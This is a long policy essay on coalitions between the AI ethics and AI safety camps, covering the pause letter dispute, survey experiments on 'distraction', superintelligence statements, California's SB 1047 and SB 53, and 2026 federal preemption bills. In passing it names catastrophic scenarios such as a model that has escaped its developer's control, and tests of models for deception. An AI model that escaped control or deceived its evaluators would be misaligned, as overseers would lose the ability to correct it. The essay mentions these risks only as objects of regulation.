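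The open letter calling for an AI pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, four of the people who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, released by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they blamed the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

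They also objected to the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which they called a "longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom 2023), meaning one that gives great weight to the distant future. According to *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they thought longtermism ignores the harm AI does now. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cited, defended the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

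This dispute is awkward for Stix and Maas, because the two sides wanted some of the same policies and still would not sign the same text. But the pause letter was not an incompletely theorized agreement, because it set out the safety faction's reasons at length. Nobody could sign it to support watermarks without also endorsing a warning about "nonhuman minds". The four critics did roughly what a judge in that position would do, which is to write a separate opinion. They might have signed a shorter letter about watermarks and audits, though it would have disappointed people who wanted a pause.

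Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a more general objection in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. She argued that AI ethics and AI safety had not split, because they had never been a single field. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) also describe separate origins in *Views on AI aren't binary*, tracing AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and social studies of science, and AI safety to control problems that theorists described in the mid-twentieth century.

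People don't need a common past to reach an incompletely theorized agreement. The Catholics and humanists who agreed about medical research had never been united. But if Bender is right, the ethics faction has no duty to reconcile with the safety faction. The safety faction would have to offer the ethics faction something, as it would any other potential ally.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

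The ethics faction's most common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threats were existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

More than a hundred organizations took a similar position in Le Monde in February 2025, before an international AI summit in France. European Civic Forum's *Joint statement* (2025) calls potential existential risks "a distraction" and cites present harms, including an Austrian employment service's algorithm that did not direct women toward computing jobs. AlgorithmWatch signed the statement although it takes long-term risks seriously, so an advocate can evidently think these risks distract from more important work without thinking they are imaginary.

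Distraction could mean that the public worries less about discrimination, that donors stop paying for work on it, or that legislators don't have time for it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

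Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

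The existential headlines did influence people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
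|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The one negative result, a drop of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies, but it did not reappear in the third, which was larger. The third study's estimate of +0.11 and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small drop but not one as large as 0.42.

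The participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were imagining human extinction. Some may not have taken the idea of extinction literally, in which case the headlines would have been less likely to distract them.

Reading five headlines once in a survey is also different from hearing about extinction for years. People who rate risks one at a time can call all of them serious, but a newspaper editor has to choose which ones to put on the front page. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to the safety faction, takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of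 attention to present problems.

The experiments did not measure funding or legislation, where the distraction argument is harder to dismiss. A regulator with a fixed staff has to choose what to investigate. The effect on funding is less clear, because a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics rather than on discrimination. Bristow and colleagues note that some safety advocates deny that their side gets more resources.

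*More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* cites the EU AI Act as a case where both factions benefited from the same political attention. That may be true of the law's passage, but the experts who drafted the code of practice for the most powerful models moved discrimination to an optional list in one version. The two concerns can therefore help each other while politicians decide whether to regulate AI, then compete when officials decide what to check.

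Even if attention is scarce, someone still has to show which danger deserves it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* responds with a principle of risk management: the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Many ethics researchers would reply that nobody has good evidence for any particular probability of extinction. The principle does not supply that evidence, but it does mean that people need a better reason to ignore the danger than that it is speculative.

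### Companies' interests and unequal terms

Critics also suspect that warnings of extinction help the companies that build AI. Saying that a product could end civilization makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors. Such warnings can also shift the discussion from what a company is doing now to what a machine might do later. Bender said the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" and was more concerned about the concentration of power in human hands (Fortune, 2023).

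Mitchell told Reuters that the priorities in the pause letter benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North use existential risk to encourage investment in digital industries while overlooking the suffering those industries cause in poorer countries. It adds that existential risks should not be dismissed entirely.

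The warnings could be true even if companies benefit from them, and companies would not benefit from everything the safety faction wants. A six-month pause would have cost the leading laboratories money, and a permanent halt would cost them far more. The suspicion is more reasonable when safety advocates ask for rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot, or for secrecy that prevents outsiders from examining a model.

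Other critics think the factions would be unequal partners. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers see the safety faction as better organized and more successful at recruiting students and placing sympathizers in influential positions. Some ethics researchers say that safety advocates have treated their expertise with contempt and dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue". Others suffered professionally for raising such problems, often at companies that now invest in the safety faction's concerns or at least claim to share them. These researchers have reason to fear that if they endorsed a joint bill, their allies would trade away the part they cared about.

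A written right to withdraw would reduce this danger. The safety faction may have more money and better access to officials, but the ethics faction would also bring advantages. The organizations behind the Le Monde statement included human-rights groups, a trade union and digital-rights campaigners from many countries. By contrast, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

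### Weak policies and scarce attention

The safety faction's main objection is that policies both factions can accept may be too weak. A law that requires companies to label AI-generated images could pass with wide support and still leave them free to build a system that nobody can control. Some safety advocates think that only drastic measures, such as an international agreement to stop training more powerful models, would prevent a catastrophe. Legislators are unlikely to consider such measures unless they understand the danger, and a coalition that talks mostly about hiring software will not explain it to them.

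Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people should say what they believe about AI danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. In his experience, listeners react to how a speaker seems to feel about a belief, so people who sound ashamed of their fears teach others not to take those fears seriously.

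In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) criticizes policy organizations for a similar reticence. Alfour works with ControlAI, a group that tries to persuade politicians to prevent superintelligence. He thinks most politicians have never heard the argument that AI poses an extinction risk, so advocates should tell them about it instead of worrying about seeming respectable.

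A safety researcher who leaves extinction out of a joint letter can still talk about it in every interview, but he may begin to avoid the subject because it embarrasses his allies. After a few years, legislators may know him only as someone who wants audits. Soares and Alfour are right that coalitions carry this risk, although advocates can limit it by agreeing from the start that each will keep speaking freely.

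In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Anton Leicht warned against a popular movement for AI safety. His argument starts from the fact that researchers do not yet know which policies will work. For example, a demand to stop at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable by the time he wrote. Experts can change their demands as they learn more, but members of a mass movement may see a change as betrayal. Such a movement also has no visible measure of success. People who campaign for safer roads can count deaths and change tactics if the number does not fall, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has gone down.

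Leicht expects a public movement for AI safety to drift toward grievances that are easier to understand, including bias, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with AI rules that do little to prevent a catastrophe. He also fears that opponents would use its most extreme members to discredit experts, and would dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured by the movement's funders.

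Leicht objects to a broad movement, but not to all cooperation. He recommends separate organizations that each represent a particular group or issue and support safety advocates in individual policy fights. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. His proposal is fairly close to Stix and Maas's, since each group would keep its own cause and join the others only for specific measures.

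*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes the argument about scarce attention by analogy to an astronomer who says that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 but keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid. The essay also compares AI safety with climate change, which became partisan, it argues, partly because activists took positions on so many other subjects. It concludes that safety organizations should take no position on any other issue and look for supporters in both parties.

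The essay's examples are housing, the Middle East and feminism, which have little to do with AI. An audit that checks for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities is not a second cause in the same sense, but it could still make safety look like a left-wing cause. In the comments, the author stresses how different the two concerns are. Someone who expects AI to end the world and someone who expects it to produce nasty deepfakes disagree about what is at stake. One commenter answers that keeping their distance from the left has already hurt safety researchers. Many joined AI companies to make the technology safer, and those companies then raced one another. The commenter thinks left-wing allies would have made the researchers more suspicious of commercial motives.

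Surveys suggest that the safety faction needs allies if it wants public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. Concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomized study of 3,467 British adults who read about various AI harms. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay contrasts PauseAI's London protest with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed and stopped a data center. (Signing a petition is easier than going to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.)

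But these findings also support Leicht. People who join a campaign because they oppose a data center will probably judge it by whether the data center gets built, not by whether a laboratory tests its models for deception. The safety faction can build a larger coalition by talking about nearer harms, but it will have less influence over what that coalition demands. Accepting this makes sense if a bill already contains the tests the faction wants, but less sense if nobody has written the bill yet.

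Joseph Miller, an organizer for PauseAI in Britain, was planning a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a group mainly concerned with present harms, when he wrote that nearly everyone in AI safety likes broad coalitions in theory but has misgivings about actual partners who do not emphasize extinction. Miller himself was enthusiastic and found the other organizers sincere.

### A common source of harm

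Gideon Futerman wanted the factions to cooperate more than Stix and Maas had proposed. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, posted under the name Deogin (2023) in the month of the pause letter, he argued that present and future harms both arise because a few AI companies can make decisions that affect everyone, with almost no supervision.

Futerman argues that if today's AI is only a "stochastic parrot" that imitates language without understanding it, companies are using promises of superintelligence to excuse the harm their products do. If superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's lives without consent. Either way, he thinks people should try to slow or stop the companies' research, reduce the hype and increase public scrutiny. He suggests limits on computing power, competition law, copyright lawsuits, and liability for harmful outputs. Futerman, who studied solar geoengineering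 (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), points out that much smaller coalitions had held back that technology for at least a decade.

The AI Now Institute also wants to organize people against concentrated power. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it recommends showing how the industry works against ordinary people and helping workers organize. It rejects both "passive alarm" and "heedless celebration of speculative futures", so it might welcome Futerman's campaign more readily than his concern about extinction.

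Futerman's coalition would need more shared theory than the one Stix and Maas described, because its members would have to agree on what causes the harm. But people who agree on a cause can respond together to a new product or scandal without negotiating from the beginning each time.

However, not every harm comes from the companies' power. A welfare office can discriminate with simple software that its own staff wrote, and a government laboratory could lose control of an advanced model as easily as a company could. The factions may also disagree about how to reduce the companies' power. Some ethics advocates want to break up the largest companies, while some safety advocates may prefer a few large ones because they are easier to supervise.

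One reader objected that the size of the danger matters. If superintelligence is far away, AI's benefits might outweigh its harms, and there would be much less reason to oppose AI companies. Futerman replied that he was writing for people who already thought the current path too dangerous. The argument works fairly well for them, but less well for someone who uses AI at work, likes it, and only wants it to stop rejecting qualified job applicants.

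### Objections to one bargain and to any bargain

Gebru rejected the pause letter, but later in 2023 she signed a statement on AI harms and policy from FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also signed it. The signatories asked policymakers to act on years of existing research into AI's harms.

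VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on science, shared the statement with a comment from a working group she belonged to. The group thought present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Gebru was therefore willing to sign a text alongside a safety researcher when it started from research like her own. Her objection to the pause letter was at least partly to its content.

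Many of the other objections are also to particular terms, so advocates could address them by changing those terms. An ethics advocate who fears losing the discrimination tests can support a bill only if it keeps them. Soares can support a bill if he remains free to say why, and Leicht can support one alongside groups with other concerns if nobody asks him to help build a movement.

Some objections would remain whatever the terms of the agreement. An ethics advocate may think that extinction claims are baseless and that appearing beside the people who make them gives the claims credibility. Leaving extinction out of the joint letter would not satisfy her, because her signature would still appear beside theirs. A safety advocate may think that only a halt will prevent a catastrophe, and that a weaker law would let legislators believe they had dealt with the danger. No measure the ethics faction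 is likely to accept would satisfy him.

Researchers could test part of the first objection with an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. They could show some people a letter signed by both factions and others the same letter signed only by the ethics faction, then ask both groups how likely they think extinction is. The second objection is harder to test, because it depends on whether a modest law makes a stronger one less likely to pass several years later.

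## Coalitions that backed the same AI policies for different reasons

Some advocates have joined coalitions despite such objections. Nate Soares, who wants people to speak openly about extinction, attended a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 about a set of AI principles. So did staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute and several religious groups. Hardly anyone in such coalitions used Sunstein's term, but many wanted the same thing for different reasons.

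### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute had argued at length for the demand in its 2023 pause letter, but it included no argument in this statement, so people could sign without endorsing anyone's reasons.

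The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Hardin (2026) quotes some of their reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned human extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called smarter-than-human machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights and a threat to "our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, preys on children and makes fortunes from advertising.

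The prohibition would do little to address Gordon-Levitt's complaint, because a company can sell a chatbot that harms children without building anything that outperforms all humans. He said that large technology companies mean such products when they say "superintelligence", so he and Russell may have wanted to prohibit different things.

The signatories could also disagree about how much they had asked for. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the same text under the heading of a moratorium. The signatories had not agreed on who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would recognize a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded.

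The institute released a poll with the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the current, unregulated development of AI. But people can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence. The better figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

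Companies kept building more capable models, and a year later the main AI safety bill in Congress dealt with audits and incident reports, not a prohibition. The statement may have made politicians more familiar with the idea of a prohibition, but the number of signatures isn't evidence that it did.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the institute announced a declaration with a much longer list of demands. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, names supporting organizations including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. Bannon, Rice, Moore, Russell and Bengio, who had all signed the earlier statement, also endorsed the declaration, as did Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

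Their reasons again differed. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to replace "the human person and our families". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, emphasized harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a handful of billionaires.

The organizers kept reasons and demands apart. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with a preamble that the institute wrote itself, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. There are 33 principles. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34, probably because one of them appears twice.)

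Some of the principles are specific enough to put in a bill:

- No government should grant AI legal personhood.
- Companies must label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
- Companies must test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts.
- Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

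The declaration also repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Other principles are much vaguer, so a union and a conservative think tank can agree that people should share AI's benefits "broadly" while disagreeing about the taxes that might achieve it.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or police surveillance, two of the ethics faction's central concerns. Perhaps nobody pressed for them, or including them would have driven away some of the coalition's conservative members. Demand Progress, a progressive group whose AI adviser went to New Orleans, thinks everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety is "counterproductive for both sides". People who work on discrimination may find that hard to accept when the coalition's principles don't mention discrimination.

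The coalition has held together so far, but it has not had to decide which principles to give up to pass the others. In the institute's poll, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but that is little evidence of how many would support prison sentences for executives. A new labeling law, for example, would also be hard to credit to the declaration, because the European Union had already adopted one.

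### The joint article by opposing forecasters

Two groups of researchers with opposing forecasts recorded their remaining disagreements more carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views.

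In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk Magazine, November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues set out eleven points of agreement, several of them about policy. They want independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems during and after training, companies to disclose their safety measures, and governments to protect whistleblowers and build up technical expertise. They all think nobody should let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

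Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* writers have explained how their reasons for backing the same policies differ. All five think researchers have not solved the problem of making AI act as people intend, and they want other safeguards in case researchers never do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect those safeguards to help greatly. The other three expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving the original problem essential. All five also oppose rapid AI progress in secret. The *AI 2027* writers fear that AI could improve itself explosively. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it down, but they think openness is useful in either case.

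The two groups also wrote down when their agreement would end. They expect AI to remain a normal technology until companies build what they call "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything the best human workers do, but faster and more cheaply. If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The lawyer and the safety researcher set no such boundary for their audit law. Kapoor and the others are also working on measurements that could show early which forecast is coming true.

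Neither group gave up its forecast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The joint article is therefore a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, even though its writers discussed their theories openly.

However, the two groups differ mainly about forecasts, and neither speaks for the ethics faction. They also didn't have to write a statute. They agreed that auditors should evaluate AI systems but did not settle who could be an auditor or what would happen to a system that failed. Less than a year later, supporters of audits were arguing about both questions.

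### Blocking a ban on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Microsoft, Meta, other large technology companies and White House advisers wanted the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

The opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws had little else in common. StateScoop describes a letter in which more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, defended protections against harms ranging from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to preserve state laws on children's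 safety and consumer privacy. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, wanted to stop Congress from helping those he called "Big Tech billionaires" (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Encode and other safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate the most capable models.

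Opponents of the ban on state AI laws all asked the Senate to delete the same provision, so they did not have to agree on which state laws were good. A lawyer could oppose the ban because it threatened a law against discriminatory hiring software, while a safety researcher could oppose it because it would stop a state from requiring tests for dangerous AI abilities.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, tried to save the ban by agreeing with Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt certain kinds of state law. But critics pointed out that states might still be unable to enforce an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, said in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that the compromise did nothing for children or consumers. Blackburn abandoned the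 deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole ban.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban on state AI regulation. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against deletion, opposed the wider budget bill, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes. Blackburn's change of mind is better evidence of the coalition's influence. She had accepted the compromise, then withdrew after others objected to it, and Cruz blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Nothing suggests that the compromise would have collapsed without those objections, although Cruz may have found it convenient to blame outsiders.

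The victory was incomplete because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

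The coalition had also defended the states' power to make AI laws, not any particular law. In 2024, Colorado adopted a broad act against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, adopted a broad AI law that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked the governor to veto it.

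### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Supporters of two California bills had to agree on what a law should contain. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action.

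These groups had different priorities. The first was mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, while Encode also worked on deepfakes. Economic Security California campaigns for guaranteed income and against corporate concentration. Its leader, Teri Olle, is interested in who decides AI's future, "whom it benefits, and who bears the risks". The bill included plans for a public computing cluster, which appealed to people worried that a few companies owned most of the computing power. SAG-AFTRA, whose members had recently gone on strike partly over AI imitations of actors, also supported the bill.

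The bill's opponents were also varied. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, start-up investors, academics who feared it would harm freely available models, and members of Congress who thought AI safety was a federal matter. They didn't need to agree on an alternative, because they only had to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His objection resembles the ethics faction's point that a simple system can do serious harm, but the industry was also putting heavy pressure on him.

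He then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The two texts differ greatly:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
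| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
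| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, this time with the Secure AI Project. Even after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic had said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. Several industry groups still opposed SB 53.

The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 were about equally diverse, so diversity can't explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. He probably signed SB 53 because it required less of companies and followed the advice of his own experts. Anthropic's support may have helped, but Anthropic also had less to object to in SB 53.

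Safety advocates got a law by giving up audits, the shutdown requirement and the power to stop a dangerous release. The ethics faction got whistleblower protections but no rule against discrimination. Two weeks later, Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers.

### The dispute over federal law in 2026

Encode and Anthropic had both supported SB 53, but a year later they disagreed about what Congress should do.

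In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill to require audits and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As with the ten-year ban, critics opposed the draft for different reasons, but this time they also wanted different changes. Obernolte and Trahan could satisfy a safety group by strengthening the federal rules, and a consumer group by leaving more state laws alone.

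The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower and covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies would have to manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, and states could not add new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. State laws that protect minors or regulate the businesses and people who use AI would remain. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules, so people could support it for either reason.

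On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the draft would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could act.

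Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both have outside evaluators examine models for catastrophic risks. Evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, but would need a license under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft also required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that the court did not have to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed available.

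Hashim also found that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules for companies' security and for AI that automates AI research. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and states could not act either, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that some congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He called the wording on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the point, because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept.

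Nearly everyone in this argument feared catastrophic risks and wanted outside evaluation, but they disagreed about who could evaluate a model and who could stop its release. People who share a theory can still disagree about a statute, especially when one of them would have to obey it. The ethics faction had less reason to join the argument because the draft left in place state laws on civil rights and children's safety.

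### Blocking a law and writing one

| Case | What people wanted | Did they stay together? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until two conditions were met | Several prominent signatories also endorsed the declaration | No US prohibition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles, some precise and some vague | So far, but no bill has tested them | No law clearly due to it |
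| Joint article | Audits, disclosure and protection for whistleblowers | Yes, with their disagreements on record | No law clearly due to it |
| Opposition to the ban on state laws | Deletion of one provision | Until the vote, but they wanted different changes to later bills | The Senate deleted it, and objections probably helped |
| SB 1047 | Audits, safety duties and limits on release | Two of the three sponsors worked together again | Newsom vetoed it |
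| SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Encode and Anthropic later split over federal law | Newsom signed a weaker law |

People who block a new law know they will keep the existing one. They can value different parts of it and still want the same vote. The opponents of SB 1047 and the opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws both won without writing anything together. People who want a new law have to choose one text from many, and some of them may prefer the existing law to the text the others choose.

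A blocking coalition also depends on how much its opponents threaten at once. The ten-year ban threatened laws on deepfakes, discrimination, children's safety and dangerous models, so almost every AI advocate had a reason to fight it. The 2026 bills would mostly override state laws on the most advanced models. The lawyer might ignore such a bill because it would leave her laws in place, while the safety researcher has to decide whether federal audits are worth the state laws he would lose. Cruz tried to narrow the ban similarly in 2025, but his exemptions did not reassure enough people.

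On 19 November 2026 Trahan outlined a change that might reunite the two concerns. Federal rules would become a minimum and states could keep "more protective" laws, which would give companies much less of the uniformity they want. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Democrats had just won a House majority, which may explain the change better than pressure from any coalition.

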